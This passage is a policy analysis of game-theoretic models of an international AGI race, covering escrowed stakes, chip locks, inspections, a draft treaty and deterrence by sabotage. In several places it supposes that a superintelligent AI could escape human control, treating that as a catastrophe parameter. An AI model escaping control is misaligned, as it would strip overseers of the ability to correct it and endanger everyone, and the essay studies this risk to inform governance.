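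A stake can also make up for a lack of trust. With K at 25, adding a stake of 10 that any country forfeits if it accelerates lowers the confidence a country needs in its rival from 80% to 40%. Together, the danger and the stake can deter two countries that are quite suspicious of each other, even though each is much smaller than the prize of 100.

This result depends on the RAND game's assumption that restrained countries still develop AGI, only more carefully, and that each keeps an even chance of being first. An agreement that stopped AGI altogether would take that chance away, so countries would be more tempted to break it.

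*Agreements Have a Clock*, by Li Gan, models a pause and illustrates how much danger it would take to make one hold without monitoring. In Gan's example, each country values survival at 1 and sole control of AI at 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one secretly advances and 40% if both race. After development costs, a pause is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race 1.0, so both would prefer an agreement to a race. But a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. By the same formula, the danger alone would deter a secret advance only if the chance of catastrophe were at least 34%, instead of 20%.

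### Future cooperation as a stake

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one develops AGI. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both restrain until either accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. A country that accelerates therefore gives up later rounds of mutual restraint. Those rounds act as a stake it never had to hand over, much like the future business a party would lose by breaking one of the self-enforcing agreements Telser described.

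AGI ends the game, so there are no later rounds in which other countries can withhold cooperation. The following example keeps the temptation at 20 and the shared cost at 10, and adds ordinary returns from AI in each round without AGI. Each country gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both accelerate, while a lone accelerator gets 4. These returns are invented, but the formula comes from the paper.

| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | Average gain now from accelerating | Average future loss | Extra stake needed |
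|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 25.2 | None |
| 25% | 3.3 | 12.0 | None |
| 50% | 5.5 | 6.0 | None |
| 75% | 7.8 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 9.1 | 1.0 | 8.1 |

In the 50% row, AGI arrives immediately half the time, and the accelerating country gains 20 − 10 = 10. Otherwise it gains 4 − 3 = 1, so its average gain is 5.5. The future loss arises only if AGI doesn't arrive immediately. The country then faces the shared loss of 10 that restraint would have avoided, and loses another 2 in each further round. There is one further round on average, so the total is 12. Since this happens half the time, the expected loss is 6, which barely exceeds the average gain and so is just enough to deter the country.

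A custodian would therefore need little or no collateral while AGI was far off and more as it came closer. As AGI's arrival in the current round becomes certain, the extra stake rises to 10, as in the one-round game. A government planning to cheat would have little reason to agree to such increases then, so the treaty would have to fix them in advance.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI is the same in every round, but acknowledge that it might grow. If officials expect it to grow, they already have less reason to value future cooperation. A government that expects an agreement to collapse in 2035 has a weaker motive to keep it in 2034, and so on back to the present. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, this reasoning destroys cooperation from the start. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive helps cooperation, because nobody knows which round is the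 last.

Cooperation can also become less valuable during a pause, because chips accumulate and a secret project would then take less time and be more expensive to police. In Gan's example, after subtracting monitoring costs, the agreement is worth 1.64 to each country at the start, 1.04 after 18 months and 0.70 after two years. An open race is worth 1.0, so by two years both countries would prefer it.

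There is a further limit on what the threat of a future race can achieve. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. If the better firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. For example, suppose that racing raises a firm's own profit by about 20% a year and cuts its rival's by 10%, and that safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. If getting ahead of it brings a constant risk of disaster, their formulas give these results:

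| Yearly risk of disaster | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing, but not permanent restraint |
| 5% to 10% | Either racing or restraint |
| Above 10% | Restraint, but not permanent racing |

For risks up to 10%, Fudenberg and Koh prove that the threat to race forever can sustain permanent restraint only if each firm would earn at least as much from restraint as from a permanent race. Either firm can start racing at any time, so the threat can't push its profits below what a race would give it. If the danger is too small to make the race unattractive, the threat won't deter either firm.

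Above 10%, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the danger to both firms comes from the leader's own AI. This is more encouraging than the RAND game, where restraint can't protect a country from an accelerating rival. But neither firm ever wins outright in this model, so it is a better description of companies sharing a market than of a state hoping to dominate the world. Restraint is also harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress for some time.

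### Why a shared catastrophe might cancel out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. First circulated in 2025 and revised in May 2026, the paper also proposes escrow as a remedy for the AGI race. Tan supposes that a state could deploy AGI now, at a cost I. The AI is safe with chance π. If it is safe, the state that deployed it, called the leader, gains V. If it isn't, both states suffer ruin at a cost of D each. The paper lets the follower receive a share S of the prize, but in a strict winner-take-all race S is zero, and the average payoffs are

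Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two payoffs. The state therefore prefers to lead whenever πV exceeds I, however bad ruin would be. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

Suppose that π is 0.9, I is 100 and D is 1,000. The prize must then reach these values:

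| Condition | Formula | Value of V required |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | I/π | 111 |
| The leader expects to gain overall | [I + (1 − π)D]/π | 222 |
| The two states together expect to gain | [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π | 333 |

If V is 150, the leader expects to lose 65 and the follower expects to lose 100. Each state would rather deploy an AI that it expects to make it worse off than wait for the other to deploy one. Tan calls the range from 111 to 222 the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of ruin to 2,000 doesn't make either state more cautious. The leader's expected loss rises to 165 and the follower's to 200, so leading is still better by 35. The region now stretches to 333.

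Collateral breaks the symmetry because only the leader can lose it. Tan would require the leader to place capital with an independent custodian before deploying. Tan calculates that this capital should equal 2D, twice each state's loss from ruin, which is 2,000 in the example. The leader would then act as if it bore the whole loss from a catastrophe, and would deploy only if V were above 333.

That figure depends on an inconsistency in the paper. Its formula multiplies the collateral by 1 − π, so the leader loses it only if the AI fails, which happens one time in ten. In the text, however, the leader forfeits the collateral for any deployment without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster follows. A certain loss of 200 has the same effect as a one-in-ten chance of losing 2,000. The tenfold difference comes from dividing the penalty by the chance of punishment, as Becker's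 theory requires.

Tan acknowledges that a penalty triggered by human extinction would leave nobody to pay it, and that 2D would exceed any state's or company's balance sheet. The version in the text, certain forfeiture, is far more practical because it would require only 2(1 − π)D, which is smaller the safer the AI is. That amount would still be impossibly large if D stood for extinction and the risk were more than tiny.

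Even the full 2D is designed to stop only deployments that leave the two states worse off in total, not to stop a state from seeking dominance. That total counts the winner's dominance as a gain of V and the loser's subjection as zero. If the leader valued dominance at 1,000, leading would beat following by 800. A deposit of 2,000 lost one time in ten would reduce that advantage by only 200 on average, so the leader would still deploy. If forfeiture were certain, the deposit would have to exceed 800 to stop it. Tan concedes that losing the deposit may be "a rational price to pay for total strategic dominance", and would combine escrow with sharing the prize.

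### Would the rival really go ahead?

Tan agrees with Abraham and colleagues at RAND on the arithmetic, but they analyze different decisions. Abraham and colleagues ask whether a state should start racing while its rival may still hold back. Tan asks whether a state should deploy when its rival is about to. The comparison behind the cancellation effect therefore leaves out the case where neither state deploys, in which both would get zero and avoid the expected loss of 65. The same cancellation appears in the RAND table whenever the rival accelerates.

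Adding the missing case to Tan's example restores deterrence. Let b again be the chance that the rival holds back if this state does. With V at 150, the state's average loss is 100 × (1 − b) if it waits and 65 if it deploys, so waiting is better if b is above 35%. If the loss from ruin is 10,000 instead of 1,000, waiting is better if b is above 3.5%. A greater danger now makes the state more cautious, provided there is some chance that its rival will wait too.

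Tan expects that a "warning shot", an AI disaster short of extinction, would leave the race much as it was unless governments responded by changing the payoffs. This follows if each side is certain that the other will go ahead. But if both have doubts, a disaster that made ruin look worse could persuade them to wait.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, gives reasons to expect mutual restraint. They grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and argue that this makes a race dangerous in three ways. States might attack a rival's project before it was finished. An AI able to defeat the world's armies might escape control. And the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. They conclude that competing states face a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma.

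In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, contradicting the text.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of cooperating. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They chose the numbers only to illustrate the structure of the game, so the one-in-nine figure has no independent support.

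Tan's cancellation also fails, at least in part, for two of their dangers. An attack on a data centre or a coup at home would mainly harm the state that raced, so each works like a private stake, except that nobody has to deposit it. But a president who expected to control the AI personally might see the domestic power it brought as part of the prize.

Another of their examples shows how easily restraint could fail. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about survival would go ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk. It would wait if inspections could bring the chance of China developing superintelligence below 10%.

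Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at risk, and they look to verification instead. This is a serious objection to relying on escrow alone. As the RAND example showed, a stake can be much smaller if it only has to close the gap between the temptation and the shared danger. But that gap may still be too wide if coming second means permanently losing independence.

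### Four possible outcomes

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. The cost of that catastrophe is expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely. Four outcomes are possible:

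- In *Preemption*, both states race.
- In *Trust*, both prefer a mutual pause, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- In *Subversion*, the leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it.
- In *Safe Harmony*, both pause.

The next table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all race with moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (σ = 0.2 in their notation).

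| Cost of catastrophe | States evenly matched | One state has an 80% chance of winning if both make the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 1 | Trust | Subversion |
| 2 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 3 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Subversion is a promising case for escrow, because only the state that is behind needs another reason not to race. If a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −1, racing raises that state's average payoff from 0.20 to 0.24. A stake worth just over 4% of a safe win would remove the incentive to race if the state always forfeited it for racing.

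Safe Harmony, in which each state pauses even if the other races, is a weaker answer to Tan than it sounds, because a "pause" in this model doesn't stop a state from winning. Two evenly matched states that both pause each have a 50% chance of winning safely, and a state that pauses against a racing rival has a 32% chance. Pausing reduces the danger because the careful state may win first. The model therefore compares careful with hasty development. A state stopped by a real moratorium while its rival raced on could not prevent the catastrophe by winning first.

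The thresholds also depend heavily on the 15% risk of catastrophe. Between evenly matched states, a mutual pause is stable only if the loss from a catastrophe is at least 0.76, and each state will pause whatever the other does only if that loss is at least 2.2. If officials thought the risk was only 5%, and that racing was just as fast, those thresholds would rise to 4.3 and 9.6.

### When the two sides see different risks

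All these arguments depend on what each government believes about the danger, and most assume both believe the same thing. In the RAND example, suppose one country puts the shared cost at 25 and the other at 10. The less worried country will accelerate whatever its rival does. If the more worried country realises this, it will accelerate too. The danger therefore deters the two countries only as much as the less worried one believes in it.

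Agreement about the danger isn't enough if the countries don't know they agree. If both rate the danger at 25 but each thinks the other rates it at 10, each will expect the other to accelerate and will accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues therefore want governments to share information until the danger is common knowledge, meaning that each side knows what the other believes and knows that its own belief is known.

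Different beliefs about the danger of AI might also justify different deposits. In the example, the less worried country needs to deposit more than 10, and once it has, its rival may not need to deposit anything. But a government could exaggerate its fear of AI to keep its deposit small, and a custodian would struggle to tell whether it was sincere.

Fear can even encourage a state to race if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. In Tan's example, each state thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance. Each therefore believes that deploying first would cut the risk of ruin by ten percentage points, which is worth 100 when D is 1,000. That offsets the whole downside of deployment, so each would deploy an AI that was otherwise worth nothing to it. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium". It grows with the harm ruin would cause, so telling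 such governments that AI is more dangerous than they thought could make them hurry.

Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, but argue that concern about losing control of AI has been rising since 2023. They cite open letters from researchers, polls in which about 60% of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity or supported a pause, and a growing network of government safety institutes. This is weak evidence about the US and Chinese governments, which matter most. The polls don't measure what Chinese leaders think, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the measures they cite, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety.

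In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They contrast this with the American belief that a race is already under way, quoting Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If they are right about China, American officials may be underestimating b, the chance that their rival would hold back. The United States could then start the race it fears, because accelerating on that mistaken estimate would give Chinese officials good reason to accelerate too.

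*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) suggests that people closely watch what a rival does. More than 300 participants played in pairs, choosing a safe or an unsafe move in each round. An unsafe move earned more than a safe one and took the player one and a half times as far, but it also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

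Players facing a maximum risk of 90% made unsafe moves about as often as those facing 60%. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one. In unplanned analyses, Fernández Domingos and Han also found signs that players took fewer risks when ahead and more when behind.

The setback in this game fell only on the player who took the risk, and only after that player had won or tied, so it resembles a stake more than a shared catastrophe. Raising its probability from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect. That comparison can't show what would happen with no penalty, and people playing for small sums are a poor guide to how governments would behave.

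## Can chip locks, early detection and threats of sabotage keep the prize out of reach?

Chip locks, inspections and threats of sabotage lower p, the chance that a breach wins, whereas an escrow raises L, the amount a defector loses if its breach fails. In the earlier example with W at 2, cutting p from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces the required stake from an impossible 1.30 to 0.47. When W is 10, no possible stake is large enough until p falls to 0.10. These tools also take effect before anyone has won, so a defector can't use its victory to cancel them.

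### From an agreed rule to a stopped chip

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, describes how a chip lock might enforce a treaty. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small second processor that checks the chip's work.

The governments first agree on a rule, such as a ban on training any model above a certain size unless it passes safety tests. Engineers write the rule into the second processor's software, and each government approves the software by signing it with a secret digital key. The processor uses matching public keys, already stored in it by the manufacturer, to confirm that the signatures are genuine. It installs the software only if every required government has signed, and then blocks any computation that breaks the rule.

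Each version of the software also expires, perhaps after three months. If the chip hasn't received a newly signed version by then, it locks or drops to a restricted mode that permits only small computations. An expiring licence is simpler because the chip needs no rules about what it may compute. The chip has an allowance that runs down with use, and a regulator tops up the allowance with a signed licence. In one proposal, a chip whose licence has run out works at 1% of its normal speed.

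An expiry date makes the penalty the default, as the snapback did for sanctions on Iran. Other governments wouldn't have to organise a punishment, since withholding a signature would be enough. But if every government must sign, any one of them can threaten to shut down all the others' chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some fraction of the signatories, such as a majority, extend the old rules when they can't agree on new ones. With three signatories, two could still join forces to extort concessions from the third.

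Most of this technology isn't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. The table gives examples.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Inspecting data centres, monitoring electricity use, checking cloud companies' records, export controls |
| Near term | Registering every advanced chip, checking chips' locations with software |
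| Needs research and development | Meters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches, licences that the hardware enforces |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments have signed |

The tools that a treaty between rivals needs most are mainly in the third row. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip meters, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, years after OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. These locks may therefore arrive too late for the first dangerous years unless governments also slow AI down by other means.

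A delay could also leave governments unable to require locks. Governments could impose locks fairly easily today because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips, but China is spending heavily to end its dependence on those companies. Countries that import chips may also refuse hardware that a foreign government can switch off, which is why Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative even where the engineering looks plausible.

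A lock is unlikely to withstand a determined state for ever. Ansari argues that it doesn't have to, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, just as broken seals reveal tampering at nuclear sites. The same evidence could help an escrow's custodian establish a breach.

### How good a chance would tempt a defector?

In an appendix, Aarne and Petrie work out when two rival blocs would keep an agreement about AI. If one bloc defects and the other finds out, both race until one of them wins or a catastrophe ruins both. Cooperation is worth 1 to each bloc, while losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The agreement is stable if

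U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

U(W) is the value of winning (W in the notation used so far), P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe (d), and P(W|D) is the chance that the first bloc to defect wins if there is no catastrophe (p). The table gives the highest chance of winning at which the agreement still holds.

| Value of winning | No risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | Risk of one in three |
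|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 15% |

Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to value winning at 1.5 and put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, so a defector would need better than a 74% chance of winning. They doubt a defector could expect such good odds if the other side could detect a breach quickly. The 10% rests partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median answer put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. The choice of 1.5 is harder to defend. It is a compromise between a value of about 1, for states that hardly want more than they have, and a value of 2 to 10, for states that value resources in proportion to their quantity. Aarne and Petrie concede that defection becomes "extremely tempting" at 2 or above.

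The appendix wrongly states that cooperation is stable whatever the odds of winning if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). Its own inequality implies that a bloc certain to win stays in the agreement only if P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W). The two formulas agree when winning is worth 2, but when it is worth 10, the printed one puts the threshold at a 10% risk of catastrophe and the correct one puts it at 90%. The printed version therefore makes it seem that a modest risk could deter the states that value winning most.

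The model also favors the agreement by assuming that the loser gets nothing, as it would with the largest possible stake. Its inequality is therefore the same as the earlier limit for such a stake when a breach risks catastrophe. Without an escrow, a failed defector might keep something. If it kept 0.8, as in earlier examples, the limit at a 10% risk would drop from 74% to 44% when winning is worth 1.5, and from 56% to 26% when it is worth 2. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer conquest by people to destruction by AI, and that this could make defection more tempting.

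There is a limit to what quick detection can achieve in this model. Someone always wins the race unless catastrophe strikes, so even a defector caught on the first day has about an even chance. That is low enough to deter it when winning is worth 2, but not when it is worth 10. To get p down to 10%, the other side would have to stop the defector's project, because merely joining the race would leave the odds near 50%. (If a race between equals usually ended with no winner, p could be much lower.)

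### Inspections or binding rules?

Aarne and Petrie conclude that a lock on every chip would probably be worse than inspections alone at holding an agreement together.

Under a verification-only agreement, inspectors or devices on the chips confirm what each side is doing, but nothing physically stops either side from cheating. If one side is caught cheating, the other can start using its own chips again the same day. The cheater's head start is only as long as the cheating went undetected, which keeps p close to one half.

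Binding rules work well while all the locks hold, because every chip enforces the agreement and no state can leave it suddenly. But if one state finds a flaw that frees its own chips, its rivals remain bound and may need months to unlock their hardware. The cheating state might even block the rule change that would release them. A state that expected to be the only one free to race could estimate p at far above one half.

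This comparison assumes that the state has already found a flaw. A state that is still looking for one has worse odds. Suppose it has a 20% chance of defeating the locks and would then have a 90% chance of winning, so that p is 0.18, and that a failed attempt leaves it with 0.95. With W at 2, the attempt is worth 1.14 on average, against 1 for complying, so the state will try. A stake of 0.17 would deter it if the custodian always collected after a failure. Locks and escrow therefore work well together when the prize is modest, because an attempt will probably fail and forfeit the stake. When W is 10, the required stake is 1.93, which is more than the state has.

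Inspections without locks leave both sides with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapses, they can immediately start doing everything it had banned. The resulting race could be faster and more dangerous than if they had never signed. In the model, this higher risk of catastrophe helps deter a breach, but it makes the result worse if deterrence fails.

Aarne and Petrie prefer inspections unless a state could win a decisive advantage, or do catastrophic damage, within hours of breaking the rules. In that case, even near-instant detection would come too late and only a lock could help. They don't find this plausible at present. It would become more plausible if a state already had a trained model able to do such damage and only the agreement kept it from running that model at full scale. An agreement that stops AI well short of that level can therefore rely on inspectors,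 but a later one may need locks despite their risks.

### Catching a breach in time

Detection lowers p only if it leaves enough time to act. The period that matters is the time a breach needs to become decisive, less the time other states need to respond. As an illustration, suppose that inspectors have a 10% chance of finding a secret project in any month, and that the project fails if other states respond before it is finished. Its chance of success is then:

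| Time the project needs | Others respond at once | Others take three months to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 8% | 11% |
| 12 months | 28% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 73% |
| 3 months | 73% | 100% |

With the largest possible stake, a party whose W is 2 complies if its chance of success is 50% or less, so this level of inspection deters it from a 12-month project but not from a six-month one. If its W is 10, the same inspection deters it only from a 24-month project, and only if other states respond at once.

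As chips accumulate during a pause, a country needs less time to catch up in secret. In the example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country six months behind a paused leader would need 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. Once the time falls below 6.9 months, in month 19, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring would postpone that point to month 32, and doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months even at the start, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan's figures depend on assumed payoffs and are not a forecast, but they suggest that inspections must get cheaper every year for an agreement to stay as safe as it was.

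Better algorithms make secret projects faster and harder to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. Their paper's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². At the historical rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without being monitored.

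The same trend shrinks the data centre that inspectors have to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power use of 100,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, at about 130 megawatts. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). If the computation needed for a project fell by two-thirds each year, its power use would drop from 130 megawatts to below 10 in about two years and four months. If the work chips do per watt also kept growing 1.6-fold each year, as it has recently, the drop would take about 20 months.

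Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into watching known chips, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as projects get smaller. A small data centre looks like many other buildings, whereas inspectors can keep watching known chips however little computation a breach requires, and a few companies control the supply of new ones. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. They looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could surely do better.

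If governments tracked every new chip from the start of an agreement, the stock of hidden chips could only shrink as they wore out. But better algorithms would make each surviving chip more useful to a defector, so the MIRI draft would also ban research into better training methods and more efficient chips. It would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. That threshold is about 600 times smaller than the smallest cluster satellites can reliably detect, so inspectors would depend on suppliers' records, electricity data, informants and visits to suspicious sites.

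Watching researchers may be easier than it sounds, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Their draft would have inspectors interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 such mechanisms, some aimed at covert projects and others at known organisations. Still, a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without attracting much attention, a risk acknowledged in the draft's commentary. A single discovery can also undo years of caution. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

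Governments could buy much more time by destroying AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to build what superintelligence requires. They decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they expect inspections to work if governments start soon.

### What the MIRI draft would do about a breach

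Under the draft, a state that suspects a violation notifies the other party, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, the treaty's Executive Council can order an inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The process could take little more than a week, which is fast enough for a breach that takes a year and much faster than the European governments triggered the snapback.

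The weak point is that the Council must approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could refuse an inspection of its own territory. The draft should be easier for the great powers to accept than the Baruch Plan, because it leaves them a veto.

If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, require the offender to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A state may also take such action without waiting for the Council if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, but except in emergencies it should try measures such as sanctions first. It must announce its purpose, limit harm to civilians and stop once the danger has passed. The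 other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

None of these penalties is automatic. The coalition could probably impose them on a small country, but enforcing them against the United States or China would depend on whether the other was willing to attack. MIRI's governance team recognises, in an essay on countries outside the agreement, that a state may rush to build superintelligence if it thinks it can finish before anyone stops it. Other states would probably try sabotage, but if they weren't sure of succeeding, they might abandon the agreement and race as well.

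A state could also leave the agreement openly. It would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other states could still attack any later attempt to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the prospect of sanctions, so they mention stronger options that their draft leaves out. One is to keep vital AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner withdrew. Patell and Guest proposed the same kind of chip escrow to secure a different promise. Another option is to fit each side's data centres with switches that let the other side shut them down permanently. Such a switch would act faster than any custodian could, but a state planning a breach could first use it to shut down the other side's data centres.

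### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states can restrain one another without a treaty. In their view, great powers would disable a rival's superintelligence project before it was finished, because the system might dominate them or escape control. Since every state can foresee this, none gains by starting such a project. They call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

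A state could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally strike data centres or the power stations that supply them. The threat is more believable than nuclear retaliation because the attacker would be trying to save itself, and because its first steps needn't kill anyone. In the model, sabotage works mainly by lowering p. If p is 0.6 without sabotage, and rivals have an even chance of stopping the project, p drops to 0.3. With W at 2 and F at 0.8, the required stake then falls from 1.30 to 0.23. With W at 10, rivals would have to stop five projects in six for even the largest stake to be enough.

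Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, with China as the state that feels threatened. For the threat of sabotage to work, China must first expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%, as given earlier). It must then do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months (60%), and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the threat restrains the United States. The estimate is a personal judgement, and the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

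Critics object that there is no clear line to defend. A nuclear attack is a distinct event, but a country can approach superintelligence through many small increases in computing power, none of which seems worth a war. Delaney replies that vague lines can deter too. Russia doesn't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, and it is more careful as a result. Limited cyberattacks could also show where the line is before anyone fires a missile. This reply is persuasive for a project that grows over several years, but less so if the last stage takes only weeks.

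A strike on American soil could also start a war between nuclear powers, and China might prefer to catch up by copying the leader's models. As in the Cold War, fear of escalation may make a government hesitate to attack, but it may also discourage a rival that fears being attacked from racing. Delaney thinks the United States would find it easier to back down if China slowed its AI work too. *Against racing to AGI* likewise predicts that the threat of sabotage would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up.

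A state could try to protect its project from sabotage by building the data centre deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that construction would take three to five times as long, that the project's total cost could rise to several hundred billion dollars, and that rivals could interfere during construction. The cost may not be much of an obstacle to companies that have already committed trillions of dollars to future spending. The delay is a better argument, because it gives rivals years to respond.

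Stronger defenses could make the standoff more dangerous without ending it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better surveillance and security may rule out covert sabotage and cyberattacks, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. A government would then have to choose between starting a war and letting its rival go ahead. The leader may also benefit most from AI that finds and repairs weaknesses in computer networks, so a rival could lose its ability to interfere when it most needed it.

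To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. States should also let rivals see enough to tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that each side needs a clear view of the other's projects and the means to disable them. A government with poor intelligence might miss a real breach or attack a harmless data centre. Mistaken attacks on states that comply would weaken deterrence, as false alarms do in an escrow.

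Sabotage therefore depends on good inspections almost as much as a treaty does. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium as unenforceable without verification and the threat of force, and the MIRI draft tries to provide both. Sabotage and treaties both work best against a project in a large, visible data centre. A project small enough to hide in an ordinary building would be safe from attack until somebody found it.

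## Would sharing the prize reduce the stake needed?

Governments could agree in advance that whoever builds very advanced AI will give the others part of the gain. Winning would then be worth less and losing would be less frightening, so a smaller penalty could outweigh the advantage of winning. Locks, inspections and sabotage are meant to keep a defector from reaching the prize, but they don't change how much it is worth.

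In the RAND game, for example, a gap of 100 between coming first and second created a temptation of 20. The shared danger offset 10 of that, and a stake had to cover the other 10. If the winner gives the runner-up 10% of the prize, the gap falls to 80, the temptation to 16 and the stake to 6. At 25%, the gap is 50 and the temptation is 10, which the shared danger fully offsets, so no stake is needed.

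A right to a share can also serve as collateral. In the escrow model, deterring a breach with a 40% chance of winning a prize of 10 required an impossible stake of 5.80. If the agreement guarantees every compliant state half of that prize, C rises from 1 to 5, and deterring the same breach requires no stake, as long as a failed defector loses its share. Unlike a deposit of gold, a right to half the prize grows with the prize.

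### How large a share?

Besides its collateral rule, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* derives the share that would stop states from deploying AI too early. As before, π is the chance that the AI is safe, V is its value if it is, I is the cost of deploying it and D is each state's loss from ruin. S is the part of V that goes to the follower, the state that didn't deploy. The average payoffs are

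Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The loss from ruin still cancels out, but leading is now better than following only if V exceeds I/[π(1 − 2S)], which rises as S grows. Tan sets this equal to the value at which the two states together start to gain from deployment, [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π. Solving for S gives

S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

With π at 0.9, I at 100 and D at 1,000, this is 100/300, or one third. In the earlier example with V at 150, leading beat following by 35, even though both states expected to lose. If the follower gets a third of the prize, the leader expects to lose 110 and the follower 55, so neither state wants to lead.

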